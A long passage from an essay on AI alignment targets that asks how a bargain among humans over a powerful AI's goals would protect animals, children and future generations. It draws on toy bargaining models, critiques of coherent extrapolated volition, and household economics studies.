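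A rule against double counting should therefore ignore care only for beings that have a seat in the bargain. If Hill's dogs have a trustee and the fish in the river don't, Hill's care for the fish should still count. Hill cares so little about the fish that this gives them little protection, but without it they would have none.

Chang worries that Dworkin's rule could go too far in another way. Some people live simply so that there is more for others. If the rule gives no weight to their reason, a planner would see their low consumption as a mistake and try to get them to consume more. People who spend their evenings sorting rubbish for the sake of the environment would seem to be wasting their time. Chang proposes ignoring people's views about how others should live or what others should have, but respecting what they choose to do with their own lives, even when their reasons are moral.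 In the towns' case, the bargain would ignore Hill's care when deciding how much land Hill gets but leave Hill free to give that land to its dogs.

### Joy and grief

If Hill's people take great pleasure in seeing their dogs run, that pleasure is part of their own welfare, and it is hard to see why a bargain should ignore it. Ng thinks earlier writers missed this because they treated all altruism alike. In Ng's terms, people "mind" how others fare when it affects their own happiness, and they are "concerned" for others when they would help them even if helping lowered their own happiness overall. Ng would count the happiness that comes from minding but not the concern.

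Some economists doubted that pure concern exists, since a person who chooses to help is presumably happier for it. Ng answers with a thought experiment in which the Devil makes you press one of two buttons. The first sends you to a life of bliss and everyone else to hell. The second gives you a very slightly less blissful life and everyone else a pleasant one. You have two seconds to choose and will remember nothing afterwards, so you can't feel guilt or satisfaction about your choice. Ng expects most people to press the second button, even though it leaves them slightly less happy.

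The reason for counting the effects of minding is clearest with grief. Suppose one of two people must die, and they are alike except that one has no close friends and the other has many relatives who would suffer terribly. Most people would hope that the second survives. Ng says that counting the relatives' suffering isn't double counting, because it comes on top of the loss to the person who dies.

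Suppose Hill's care for its dogs is 0.5, of which 0.2 is the pleasure its people take in them and 0.3 is further concern. If the dogs have a trustee and the bargain counts only the pleasure, the dogs get 0.34, Hill gets 0.21 and Shore gets 0.45. These shares lie between the results of ignoring all of Hill's care and counting all of it.

Ng's distinction is convincing, but it brings back some of what Dworkin wanted to remove. A dog whose owners delight in it will again get more than a stray with the same needs. Each animal's welfare counts exactly once, but popular animals do better because their happiness also makes people happy. Someone who finds the same result unacceptable for a much-loved child and an orphan can avoid it only by ignoring some real human joy or grief.

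Ng's line is also hard to draw in practice. Parents who help their children usually feel good about it, and may not know themselves whether they would help without that feeling. Dworkin's categories have a similar problem. Chang points out that any external preference can be redescribed as a personal one if the "goods" a person can enjoy include the satisfaction of knowing that others are doing well.

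### Generations that are loved equally

If everyone received the same amount of care, double counting would raise everyone's weight by the same proportion and make no difference. Successive human generations may receive nearly equal care. Eden (2024), in *The Irrelevance of Intergenerational Altruism for Social Discounting*, asks how much parents' love for their children should affect decisions that trade one generation's living standards against another's.

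In a two-generation model that follows earlier work by the economists Farhi and Werning, a planner adds up the utilities of parents and children and gives both generations the same direct weight. If parents care about their children's living standards half as much as their own, the parents' living standards get a weight of 1 and the children's get 1.5, with 1 coming from the children's utility and 0.5 from the parents'. The parents' love therefore adds to the weight that the children already have.

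Eden adds the grandparents, who care about the parents in the same way. The parents' weight also rises to 1.5, so the two younger generations are equal again. If the generations continue forever and the population grows at a constant rate, everyone's weight rises by the same amount, and the planner can ignore the increase.

This cancelling out requires the planner to give future generations enough weight in their own right. In Eden's standard case, the planner's discount from one generation to the next must be smaller than the discount parents apply to their children's welfare. If the planner discounts more steeply than parents do, the weight of distant generations depends on how much parents care, and no longer on the planner's own discount rate.

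Population growth hasn't been constant, so Eden also estimates the remaining error. When parents have fewer children, each child may receive more love, which gives later generations a little extra weight. Using historical population figures and projections, Eden finds that a planner who gives every generation equal direct weight and ignores altruism would get the annual discount rate wrong by at most 0.01 percentage points over the next thousand years. Even if the planner discounted future generations by 10 percent a year, the error would be at most 0.15 percentage points.

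These small errors depend on counting what past generations wanted. Eden gives some reasons to count it, such as the value of a rule that lets people trust that their wishes will be respected after they die. But the dead take no part in a bargain over an AI. If the planner starts with the generation now alive, nothing cancels that generation's love for its children. The error over the next 25 years is about 0.25 percentage points a year, or roughly 6 percent over the generation. With a 10 percent discount rate, the error is about 2 points a year. In both cases it shrinks for people born much later.

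Eden's planner also adds utilities instead of multiplying gains, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a Nash bargain. But it suggests that double counting is more worrying when some of the voiceless are loved much more than others. If Hill and Shore love their children about equally, giving all the children trustees and also counting their parents' love may not favour any child much over the others, though it would favour children in general over adults. Dogs, pigs and fish are loved very unequally, so the extra count can change how much each of them gets.

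### A trustee who only tops up

Another way to avoid double counting is to keep counting the bargainers' care and have the trustee supply only what is missing. Suppose the towns agree that the dogs should have at least 0.35 units of land. Hill and Shore first bargain as before, with Hill's care included. If the dogs get less than 0.35, the trustee takes the shortfall in equal amounts from the two towns.

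Counting the dogs exactly once gives Hill a strong reason to hide its care for them. If Hill is open about it, the towns' bargain gives Hill 0.125, Shore 0.625 and the dogs 0.25. The trustee then takes 0.05 from each town for the dogs, which leaves Hill with 0.075. If Hill pretends not to care, the towns split the land evenly and the trustee takes 0.175 from each, which leaves Hill with 0.325. The dogs get 0.35 either way.

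| Top-up to 0.35 | Hill's land | Shore's land | Dogs' land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill admits its care | 0.075 | 0.575 | 0.35 |
| Hill hides its care | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.35 |

Even without a trustee, Hill could gain 0.125 in utility by hiding its care. The top-up doubles that gain to 0.25, because half of the dogs' land now comes out of Shore's share and Hill doesn't have to give them anything.

An AI might be able to tell what Hill's people really want, which would make lying difficult. But Hill could still send negotiators who dislike dogs, or its people could let their affection fade. Below the target, caring more loses Hill land without helping the dogs, because the trustee takes that much less from Shore.

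When both towns care, the dogs can lose as well. Suppose Hill and Shore each care about them at 0.3. If both are honest, they give the dogs 0.36 and keep 0.32 each, so the trustee has nothing to do. If Shore alone hides its care, it ends up with 0.415 and Hill with 0.235, which gives Hill a reason to hide its care too. When both hide it, each town has 0.325 and the dogs have 0.35. The towns are then very slightly worse off than when both were honest, and so are the dogs. The target was meant as a minimum, but the dogs get exactly that amount whenever neither town would exceed it alone.

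Hiding care isn't always harmful. When Hill does it in the first example, the dogs lose nothing and the towns share the cost equally, which is arguably fairer if both have a duty to protect the dogs. Hiding care is much more dangerous if the towns base the target on how much people seem to care, because everyone who hides their care then lowers the target too.

The trustee would also have trouble measuring how much people care, even if nobody tried to hide it. Bergstrom describes surveys that ask how much a household would pay to increase the number of whooping cranes, a rare North American bird. Some people may answer as if the cranes depended on them alone, and others as if everybody had to pay the same tax. When researchers later asked people why they had answered a similar survey about restoring wildlife as they did, about 40 percent said they wanted to do their fair share. What such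 people report depends on what they expect others to give, so it is a poor measure of how much they care.

Johansson and Kriström call the general problem a catch-22. A survey can handle pure altruism correctly if it asks people for the most they would pay and tells them that everyone else will pay their own full value. But people can try to influence the result by naming a very high or very low figure. A yes-or-no question at a fixed price can remove that temptation, but a pure altruist's answer then depends on whether the price is good or bad for the people she cares about. In one of their examples, an altruist whose private value is 198 would say yes at any price up to about 264, because she thinks the other person is getting a bargain. If the other person valued money more, she would say no to any price above about 159.

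Giving the dogs a trustee with a fixed amount of power, and ignoring the towns' care for them in the bargain, avoids most of these problems. Nobody has to measure Hill's affection, and Hill gains nothing by hiding it, because Hill's share is 0.4 however much it cares. The towns would still have to decide how much power the trustee should have, and Shore would have good reason to argue for less.

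## Whether selfish or hostile bargainers can exploit other people's care

A trustee with a fixed amount of power removes Hill's reason to hide its love of dogs, but anyone who knows about that love may still use it against Hill. Until now Shore has only been indifferent to the dogs, so if the talks failed, they got nothing, but nobody hurt them.

### A threat against the dogs

Suppose Shore threatens to hurt the dogs if there is no deal, and everyone believes the threat. The harm would lower the dogs' welfare to −0.4. Because Hill's care for the dogs is 0.5, its disagreement payoff drops from 0 to −0.2. Shore's stays at 0, since it loses nothing by hurting the dogs and gets no pleasure from it.

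The dogs still get 0.25, as in the original bargain over 1 unit of land, because disagreement payoffs don't affect their share while both towns keep some land. The towns divide the other 0.75 so that their gains are equal. Hill's gain now consists of its land x, the 0.5 it gets from the dogs' welfare and the 0.2 it gets from averting the harm:

x + 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.75 − x

Hill ends up with 0.025 instead of 0.125, and Shore with 0.725 instead of 0.625. Shore has taken 0.1 from Hill, half the loss that the harm would have caused Hill, without harming any dogs. With worse threats, Shore takes the rest of Hill's land and then starts to take the dogs' land.

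| Dogs' welfare if the talks fail | Hill's land | Shore's land | Dogs' land |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| −0.4 | 0.025 | 0.725 | 0.25 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| −2 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.11 |

Hill therefore gives up its own land before the dogs lose any. When there are 10 units to divide, Shore would have to threaten to lower the dogs' welfare to −18.5 before they lost land. But the dogs may be less protected if Hill cares about them more. If Hill's care is above 0.58, it keeps no land even without a threat, so a threat of −0.4 immediately cuts the dogs' share from 0.33 to 0.26. The dogs also lose land immediately if each extra unit of its own land benefits a town less, because Hill then divides whatever it gets with them in fixed proportions, and their share falls from 0.1 to 0.094.

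A trustee doesn't solve this problem. If the dogs have a trustee with as much power as each town and the bargain ignores Hill's care, the same threat lowers the dogs' share from 0.2 to 0.14. The trustee can give up only the dogs' land, and half of what it gives up goes to Hill.

People do make such threats. *Animal-Inclusive Protection Order Statutes* (Fitzgerald, 2025) reviews research on abusers who use pets to control their partners. In a study of callers to the US National Domestic Violence Hotline, 37 percent said their abuser had threatened to harm or kill a pet, and 29 percent said the abuser had harmed or killed one. Half would not consider going to a shelter without their pet. Other studies found that abusers were more likely to mistreat the animals their victims were most attached to, which fits the model, since a threat yields more when the other side cares more.

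The Nash solution assumes that the parties always reach a deal, so nobody in the model ever carries out a threat. The hotline figures give reason to doubt that assumption, though not all of the harm was a carried-out threat. Survivors tend to see threats against their pets as deliberate attempts at control, but they are less likely to see physical abuse of the pets that way.

The person making the threat does not need to hold the victim's own pet. Snopes describes a website whose owner had found a rabbit outdoors on a rainy night and threatened to eat it at Easter unless visitors sent a million euros. Anyone who can get hold of an animal, or create a mind that can suffer, can threaten people who care about such beings.

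Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) raises this problem for a future in which groups with different values bargain over vast resources. In its example, Alice doesn't care about animals and threatens to mistreat many of them unless Bob gives her resources. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources even if nobody ever carried out a threat. If suffering matters more than happiness, or takes fewer resources to produce, using even a small fraction of resources to carry out threats could cancel most of the good in the future.

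### Bargainers who want harm for its own sake

Shore would rather have land than hurt dogs. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Thomas Cederborg (2023) considers people who really want others to suffer, such as fanatics who believe that heretics deserve eternal torture. Cederborg argues that one way of carrying out CEV would give such people enormous power.

That version uses the parliament suggested on Arbital, with a delegate for each person. The delegates negotiate as if a random draw would settle the vote, so the disagreement point is a world in which one person, chosen at random, decides everything. The draw never takes place, but negotiating as if it would gives minorities some leverage. Without that leverage, as Cederborg explains in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), a united 51 percent who thought it would be "sort of nice"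 to hurt the other 49 percent could do so.

In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky illustrates the flaw with a population in which 1 percent of people want to create a hell for everyone but themselves. Give heaven a value of 1, nothing at all a value of 0 and hell a value of −100. If the other 99 percent would all choose heaven, the random draw is worth this much to each of them:

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

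This is slightly worse than nothing, so ordinary people would prefer a deal in which the fanatics took the whole future for their own purposes but tortured no one. If hell were 1,000 times as bad as heaven is good, the draw would be worth −9.01. People would then accept some torture to avoid the risk of worse, which is the outcome Cederborg describes.

These figures show the worst deal that ordinary people would accept, but a Nash bargain may give them a better one. Suppose one of 100 bargainers is a fanatic who values owning the whole future as much as running a hell. The Nash solution gives him about 1 percent of the future if hell is 10 times as bad as heaven is good, 2 percent if it is 100 times as bad, 11 percent if it is 1,000 times as bad, and everything if it is 10,000 times as bad. If he values owning the future only a hundredth as much as running a hell, he gets practically everything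 when hell is 100 times as bad. If he wants only other people's misery, so that his gain is always their loss, no deal can be better for both sides than the draw, which is worth −0.01 to the others when hell is 100 times as bad.

The Nash product limits what a fanatic can extract when something harmless would satisfy him, but even then he gets more if he threatens worse harm. Cederborg makes the same point about the parliament with the example of Steve, who wants everyone punished but will settle for extra influence over distant galaxies. Steve gets more of this influence if he is more hateful.

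In Cederborg's main example, the fanatics also exploit the heretics' care for others. The fanatics most want the heretics to suffer the worst punishment a powerful AI can devise. To avoid this, the heretics' delegates agree to a lesser punishment, in which the AI creates 10¹⁵ new minds for each heretic, designs them so that this heretic will care about them as much as possible, and then tortures them. None of these minds has any say. In a variant that Cederborg gives in the comments on *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, some heretics are willing to convert, and they vote to let the fanatics torture those who aren't, partly to save themselves and partly to protect future beings they care about.

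One commenter objected that this works only if there is no limit to how bad an outcome can be for someone. If the lesser punishment is already close to that limit, it isn't worth accepting to avoid a small chance of the greater one. Cederborg agreed that the heretics would then refuse, but thought a clever AI could always devise something much worse than anything a person can comprehend. The commenter may be right about the most extreme version, but a limit doesn't help in milder cases such as Steve's, where the outcomes are nowhere near it.

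Even people who seem to care about animals could have this advantage. Cederborg imagines two activists, Todd and Jeff, who both say they oppose all suffering. Todd means it, but Jeff expects everyone to give up meat once they know the facts, and will want anyone who still wants meat after that to be punished. Nobody could tell the two apart in a political debate, yet the parliament would give one Jeff far more power than a large number of Todds.

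Yudkowsky accepted the argument and called it more than sufficient reason not to start from a random dictator. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot the problem, possibly including himself, wasn't reliably smart enough to build CEV. According to *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)* (2024), by Cederborg and Chi, the flaw had gone unnoticed for years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had proposed the parliament for one person torn between several moral theories. Moral theories rarely require that other theories suffer, but among billions of people, some will want to hurt others.

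Adding up everyone's utilities instead of bargaining has its own weakness. Cederborg considers an AI that rescales each person's utilities to vary by the same amount and then maximizes the sum. Most people would find many possible futures nearly as good as the best one. Someone who wants exactly one future, and finds all others equally worthless, gets an enormous utility for that future after the rescaling and can outweigh billions of people, even if that future is terrible for everyone else.

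### When most people would enjoy the harm

Hostile people may also be in the majority, which Yudkowsky calls the "selfish bastards" problem. Suppose 90 percent of people, even after reflection, would happily let others own and hurt artificial people as long as they were owners too. With equal power and equal gains, the other 10 percent would have to object more than nine times as strongly to prevent this, and Yudkowsky assumes they don't.

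He then considers why the AI's builders might share power with such a majority. Fairness is a poor reason, since the result is unfair to the artificial people. The builders don't depend on the majority's support, because in this scenario the majority never gave any. They also can't defer to the majority's extrapolated wishes as wiser than their own, because the builders would still find those wishes horrible after all the reflection that CEV allows.

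Yudkowsky suggests a check in stages:

- The AI works out what everyone's CEV would be, as though nobody were going to check it.
- It then extrapolates the wishes of the people who contributed to the project, weighted by their contribution. These wishes can approve or reject everyone's CEV but can't amend it.
- If they reject it, the AI works out a fallback CEV. This starts from all living humans again but drops any part of a person's extrapolated wishes that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if it had unchecked power.
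- The contributors' extrapolated wishes approve or reject the fallback. If they reject it too, the AI shuts down safely and people think again.

The contributors' extrapolated selves must judge only whether a plan is too horrible to allow, not whether they could get something better by rejecting it. Without this restriction, the check would give them a second chance to bargain. Yudkowsky sees a kind of poetic justice in the fallback, because if people may use power with no concern for others, they have little reason to complain when the builders do the same and exclude them.

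The check could stop Cederborg's hell, because most contributors would presumably reject it. But artificial people get no vote at any stage, so their protection depends entirely on the contributors' care. If 90 percent of the contributors would also enjoy owning slaves, they may approve. A man who respects every human being but regards artificial people as property would also pass the fallback's test if "others" means only humans. Arbital considers a similar check for a CEV that includes animals, but ultimately relies on the argument that the project doesn't need the animals' cooperation.

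### Leaving out hostile wishes

Cederborg's remedy resembles Harsanyi's exclusion of malice but gives the potential victim a say. The AI would count a preference about Steve only if that preference expresses concern for his well-being or Steve approves of counting it. The fanatics could then no longer threaten him with hell, because their wish to send him there would not influence the AI.

This remedy assumes that the AI can tell concern from hostility, which is difficult when the hostile person sincerely believes that punishment is just or good for the sinner. It also means that the AI no longer simply does what the group wants. In Cederborg's example, Dave likes to crack his knuckles, and everyone else wants the AI to change him so that he no longer enjoys it. Under Cederborg's rule, the AI must leave him alone.

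The rule applies only to the people whose wishes the AI starts from, so it protects Steve but not Hill's dogs. Extending it to ignore every hostile wish about a dog or an artificial person would not stop Shore's threat, because Shore has no hostile wish to ignore and is using the dogs only to get land.

### Refusing to give in

Hill could instead announce that it will bargain as though Shore had made no threat. If Shore believes this, it does better to accept its original 0.625 than to end up with nothing. Shore then has nothing to gain from making a threat.

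But the dogs bear much of the risk. If Hill gives in to the threat of −0.4, its utility is 0.525. If Hill refuses, its utility is 0.625 if Shore backs down and −0.2 if Shore carries out the threat. By Hill's own standards, refusing is worthwhile if the chance that Shore carries out the threat is below about 12 percent. The dogs get 0.25 units of land whether Hill gives in or Shore backs down, so Hill's refusal can only hurt them in this bargain. A trustee might reasonably ask Hill to give in. Refusal helps the dogs only if it discourages later threats, and it can't discourage a fanatic who would enjoy carrying them out.

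### A disagreement point without harm

Another remedy is to redefine the disagreement point. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, the pseudonymous writer Diffractor criticizes bargaining rules that reward people for inventing ways to hurt each other. Under one such rule, someone who becomes able to do something the other side would pay $1,000 to prevent can demand $500 for not doing it. Shore's gain follows the same pattern, since 0.1 is half of the 0.2 that Hill would lose if the harm were carried out.

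Diffractor proposes that each side's fallback should be what it would want to do if the talks failed, given what the other side would do. If hurting the dogs leaves Shore even slightly worse off, Shore wouldn't want to do it once there was no deal left to win. The disagreement payoffs then return to zero, and Hill gets its 0.125 back. Diffractor admits that there may be many such fallbacks and no obvious way to choose among them, and that the idea is hard to extend to more than two parties. A commenter adds that the rule gives people a reason to change their preferences before the talks, because Shore's threat would count if its people came to enjoy hurting dogs.

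This remedy therefore works against bluffs but not sincere cruelty. It also doesn't protect animals when harming them is profitable. If Shore would drain the dogs' marsh for farmland without a deal, it isn't bluffing, and Hill must still concede something to prevent it.

Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, looks for protection in boundaries such as skin, fences and national borders. A disagreement point, which is what happens without a deal, is stable only if people have a safe place to go when they walk away. Nash recognized this in 1953, when he wrote about how the parties' behaviour can change the disagreement point. Norms against threats, and norms that let people do as they like at home, help provide that safe place.

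How well a boundary protects a voiceless party depends on whose home that party lives in. A boundary around Hill protects the dogs there, but a boundary around Shore would also stop Hill from rescuing the dogs in Shore. Abused partners face the same difficulty when the pet lives with the abuser. By the time of Fitzgerald's study, 41 US states and Washington, DC, let courts include pets in protection orders, which gives the animal some protection of its own. But states with these laws were less likely than others to have shelters with programmes for pets, so some people who fled may still have had to leave an animal behind.

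Both towns would have to accept a ban on threats, and Forethought doubts that a ban would be both stable and agreeable to everyone. Shore loses 0.1 by accepting one. If Hill could also threaten something that Shore loved, and Shore would lose 0.2 if it were harmed, the two threats would cancel out and both towns would get their original shares. Both would then have good reason to ban threats, since carrying them out would hurt both. But a town that loves nothing the other can harm has no such reason, and that is the town from which the dogs most need protection.

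## How well parents' care protects children and later generations

Care is more likely to protect children than Hill's dogs, because nearly every bargainer loves some child, while Shore doesn't love the dogs. Households also provide real-world evidence of how well care protects those with no say, because parents decide how to spend the family's money and time, and a small child can neither veto the budget nor leave. If care often fails children at home, it is unlikely to be enough for anyone who has no say in a bargain over an AI.

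### Children in the household budget

In 2005, the economists Blundell, Chiappori and Meghir added children to the collective model of the household, in which couples reach efficient agreements. Each parent cares about their own consumption and leisure and about the children's welfare, which the parents produce with money and time. The children have no bargaining power. The household maximizes

μU₁ + (1 − μ)U₂

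where U₁ and U₂ are the parents' utilities and μ, a number between 0 and 1, is the first parent's power. If each parent's utility is simply their own welfare plus a₁ or a₂ times the child's, the child's effective weight is

μa₁ + (1 − μ)a₂

Suppose the mother's care for the child is 0.6 and the father's is 0.2. With equal power, the child's weight is 0.4. It rises to 0.48 if the mother has 70 percent of the power and falls to 0.32 if the father does. If the parents cared equally, the child's weight would not depend on which of them had the power, and James Mill's idea that a father can speak for the whole family would be much safer.

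Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen (2010), in *Married with children*, estimated a model of this kind for 212 Dutch couples in which both parents had jobs. Each parent reported how they had spent the past week and what they normally bought for themselves, the children and the household. On average, the couples had about two children and spent 479 euros a month on them, compared with a little over 300 euros on each parent's private purchases. Mothers spent about 15 hours a week looking after the children and fathers about 9.

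Both parents' choices depended on the children's welfare, and a husband's power rose with his wage relative to his wife's. To find out which parent cared more, Cherchye and colleagues used the estimates to compare two couples. In the first, the wife earned 10 euros an hour and the husband 7. In the second, the wages were reversed, so the wife had less power. The model implied that the children did better in the second couple, whereas they should have done worse if mothers cared more.

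This is weak evidence that Dutch fathers care more, because the sample was small, the equations had several possible solutions, and a change in wages alters the cost of a parent's time as well as that parent's power. It still counts against assuming that mothers always care more. Many of the studies suggesting that they do used data from developing countries.

Even when parents care, children may get much less than adults. This is hard to measure because household surveys usually record what a family buys but not who uses it. Dunbar, Lewbel and Pendakur (2013), in *Children's Resources in Collective Households*, used survey data from Malawi to infer each person's share of everything the family consumed. They inferred the shares from how spending on men's, women's and children's clothing varied with the family's budget and size. The method assumes that these shares don't change with the family's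 total spending, and that people's tastes for clothing are similar in certain ways.

They found that children received a substantial share but were still poor more often than their parents. Mothers also seemed to give up more for their children than fathers did. Standard poverty figures treat everyone in a household as equally well off, so they understate how many children are poor. These findings are consistent with parents in Malawi loving their children. A parent with very little can care a great deal and still keep more than an equal share, just as Hill could love its dogs and keep most of its land.

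### Paying the mother instead of the father

If one parent cares more about the children than the other does, moving money between the parents should change how much the children get. But parents' incomes don't vary at random, and families in which the mother earns more may differ in many other ways. Economists have therefore looked for changes in the law that moved money from one parent to the other.

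The best-known change was in the United Kingdom in the late 1970s, when the government moved support for children from fathers' pay to a cash benefit for mothers. Lundberg, Pollak and Wales (1997) compared national data on family spending before and after the change, and found that families with children afterward spent more on women's and children's clothing relative to men's. If each household had pooled its income and acted as one person, changing who received the benefit would have made no difference.

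*Who Benefits from Child Benefit?* (Blow, Walker and Zhu, 2007) points out that the economist Julie Hotchkiss later found the same shift from men's to women's clothing among couples without children, who received no child benefit. Fashions or prices may explain part of the original result. But data on individual households show no similar shift among childless couples, and suggest that families with children also spent more on toys and pocket money and less on cigars and pipe tobacco. The evidence that mothers spent the money differently is fairly good, though spending on clothing and toys is only a rough guide to how a child is doing.

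A later reform gave more mixed results. In 2003 the UK replaced a benefit usually paid with the main earner's wages, and the part meant for children now went to whichever parent mainly looked after them. The old benefit was large, averaging about 81 pounds a week in families whose main earner made about 201. Fisher (2014), in *British Tax Credit Simplification, the Intra-household Distribution of Income and Family Consumption*, studied 3,757 couples with children. He compared changes in spending among low-income couples, who were likely to receive the benefit, with those among middle-income couples, who mostly weren't.

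Families' spending showed no statistically clear change in any of 11 broad categories, such as food, clothing or recreation. But within these categories, low-income families spent more on toys and musical instruments and less on gambling. The largest changes were in things the whole family shares, with more spent on home improvements and less on holidays. Fisher thinks the overall effect on children is unclear, because a child may benefit from either.

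Low-income families also reduced their maintenance payments, which a separated parent makes for children who live elsewhere. These were probably mostly the father's children from an earlier relationship. A mother with more control over the budget may have helped the children in her own home partly by spending less on others she had less reason to love. Children's protection can thus depend on which household they live in, even when the same father cares about both households.

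Money can also reach children through their fathers. According to Fisher, the economists Gregg, Waldfogel and Washbrook studied the older benefit when the UK introduced it in 1999 and paid it through the working parent's wages. They found that families spent more on children's clothes, books, fruit and vegetables. Their study doesn't show whether mothers would have spent even more if they had received the money.

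### When extra money goes to the adults

Blow and colleagues studied child benefit between 1980 and 2000, when it already went almost entirely to mothers. Its real value fell gradually with inflation and sometimes jumped when the government changed the rate. Parents spent an unusually large part of the extra money from these increases on themselves, and couples with one child spent about half of each additional pound on alcohol.

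The same happened among single parents, so a struggle between husbands and wives can't explain it. But it happened only with unexpected changes, while parents treated gradual changes due to inflation like any other change in income. Blow and colleagues conclude that parents were already shielding their children from ups and downs in the family's income. In a bad year, parents cut back on their own pleasures, so when they unexpectedly had more money, they spent it first on what they had given up.

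This is a generous interpretation, but it explains better than plain selfishness why expected and unexpected changes had different effects. It also fits the version of the towns' bargain in which Hill gives its dogs 0.25 units of land whether there is 1 unit to divide or 10. If parents behave the same way, their care will protect children in hard times, but the children may get little of any windfall.

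What a payment is called may also affect how parents spend it. Peter Kooreman found that in the Netherlands, married couples with one child spent child benefit on children's clothes more readily than other income, perhaps because they thought of it as the child's money. As Blow and colleagues note, he found no significant effect for larger families or single mothers, and a study in Slovenia found none.

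### Grandmothers and grandfathers in South Africa

Children's physical condition is more direct evidence of how well adults look after them than what households buy. Duflo (2003), in *Grandmothers and Granddaughters*, studied the expansion of South Africa's old-age pension at the end of apartheid. Black women could receive the pension from age 60 and men from 65, if their incomes were low enough. Most recipients got 370 rand a month, about twice the median income per person in rural areas. More than a quarter of Black children under five lived with a pensioner, usually a grandparent.

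A survey in late 1993 covered 9,000 households of all races and measured their young children. Duflo's main estimates are based on 1,533 girls and 1,627 boys between six months and five years old. She used both weight for height, which responds quickly to food and illness, and height for age, which reflects nutrition since birth.

Households with pensioners were poorer than others, so comparing their children directly would have been misleading. For weight, Duflo therefore allowed for the presence of grandparents who were almost old enough for a pension, and looked for an extra difference once somebody reached the qualifying age. For height, she compared younger children, who had benefited from the expanded pension since birth or nearly so, with older children, who had spent much of their early lives before the expansion. If the pension improved nutrition, the younger children in eligible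 households should have been closer in height to other children their age than the older ones were.

The two methods gave very similar results. The table shows the estimated effect of a pension in standard deviations, measured against well-nourished American children.

| Who received the pension | Girls' weight for height | Girls' height for age | Boys' weight for height | Boys' height for age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
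| A woman | +1.19 | +1.16 | +0.58 | +0.28 |
| A man | −0.10 | −0.07 | −0.69 | −0.47 |

Only the two effects of women's pensions on girls are clearly different from zero, and both are very large. Children living with a woman of pension age were on average 1.38 standard deviations shorter than the American children, so a gain of 1.16 would have closed most of that gap. The mother's mother was the only grandparent whose eligibility made a clear difference to girls' weight.

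The evidence that a pension does more for children when a woman receives it is weaker than it looks in the table. Far fewer children lived with an eligible man, so the estimates for men are imprecise. If women's and men's eligibility had the same effect on girls' weight, a gap as large as the one Duflo found would appear by chance about 11 percent of the time. The gap between girls and boys is even less certain, because the estimates for boys are imprecise too.

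Pensions might also have changed who lived with whom. To check this, Duflo compared children by whether they had a living grandparent old enough for a pension, wherever that grandparent lived. The effect of grandmothers' pensions on girls' height remained positive but shrank to 0.40 and was no longer clearly different from zero. A smaller effect is roughly what one would expect, because fewer of these children lived with a pensioner, but the result leaves some doubt.

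The household studies suggest that the weight a child's interests get often depends on which relative controls the money. They don't show that women always care more, since the Dutch estimates suggest the opposite. In South Africa, the same monthly sum may have greatly improved a girl's health or done little for her, depending on which grandparent received it. This is worrying for those who rely on care for protection, because most of the adults in these families presumably loved the child. The protection a trustee gave children would at least not depend on which relative held power.

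### Caring about other people's descendants

Parents can feed their own children, but much of what later generations need, such as a stable climate, depends on what all parents do. Surveys and experiments suggest that people care about future generations in general as well as their own families. In *Cross-Dynastic Intergenerational Altruism*, Nesje (2022) studies what happens to this wider care when each family decides alone how much to save.

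In a version with two families, each gives some weight to its own next generation and some to the other family's. When one family saves for its children, this also pleases the other family, but the first has no reason to take that into account. Suppose each family gives a weight of 0.5 to its own next generation, 0.1 to the other's and 0.4 to itself. On Nesje's assumptions, which include utility that rises with the logarithm of consumption, each family would save 52 percent of its wealth. If they coordinated, each would save 60 percent, and both would be better off by their own standards.

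The gap matters because economists often infer how much people care about the future from how much they save. The economist William Nordhaus discounted future people's welfare by 1.5 percent a year in an influential model of climate policy. Nesje calculates that this rate should fall to 1.2 percent if people's care for other families' descendants adds 10 percent to the care inferred from their saving. If it adds 20 percent, the rate should fall to 0.9 percent, which increases the weight given to the welfare of people living 100 years from now by 81 percent.

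These percentages are illustrative, and nobody has measured how much people care in this way. But the result supports the view that care is enough, because it suggests that a bargain could protect later generations better than families acting separately. Similarly, Hill and Shore gave the dogs four times as much land when both cared about the dogs and bargained together.

### A plan that loving parents might choose

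Even a coordinated plan can leave later generations badly off. *Inequality and Social Discounting* (Farhi and Werning, 2007) describes a model in which parents care about their children, who care about theirs, and so on forever. An imaginary planner makes the best possible plan for the first generation, counting later generations only through this chain of care. Inequality between families then grows without limit, and the consumption of almost every family falls towards zero.

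The reason is that the planner in the 2007 model can't see how urgently each person needs to consume. The planner wants to help those in greatest need, but anyone could claim to be one of them. So people who ask for more now have to give something up, and because they care about their descendants, the planner can reduce what their descendants get. The less a parent asks for, the better off the children are. Each generation inherits these differences and adds its own.

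Almost everyone can end up poor even though average consumption never changes. Suppose each generation's consumption is equally likely to be 1.5 times or 0.5 times its parents'. A family with equal numbers of good and bad generations loses a quarter of its consumption with every pair, so it has about 6 percent of what it started with after 20 generations and less than a tenth of 1 percent after 50. The average across all families stays the same because a shrinking number of very lucky families consumes nearly everything.

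The parents agree to such a plan because they care so little about distant descendants. If each parent gives a child 0.6 of the weight they give themselves, the tenth generation after them gets about 0.006. The first generation gains from better insurance now, while the misery falls mostly on descendants to whom it gives almost no weight.

### Giving the child a direct weight

Farhi and Werning show that the collapse doesn't happen if the planner also values later generations directly. Two generations are enough to see the change. Let the parent consume c₀ and the child c₁, and let β be how much the parent cares about the child. The parent's welfare is u(c₀) + βu(c₁). If the planner adds a direct weight α on the child, the total becomes

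u(c₀) + βu(c₁) + αu(c₁) = u(c₀) + (β + α)u(c₁)

Giving the child direct weight α raises the total weight on the child, which economists call the discount factor, from β to β + α. Eden found that parents' love roughly cancels out over many generations if each generation also has enough direct weight, but the direct weight, not parents' love, keeps the weight on later generations from collapsing.

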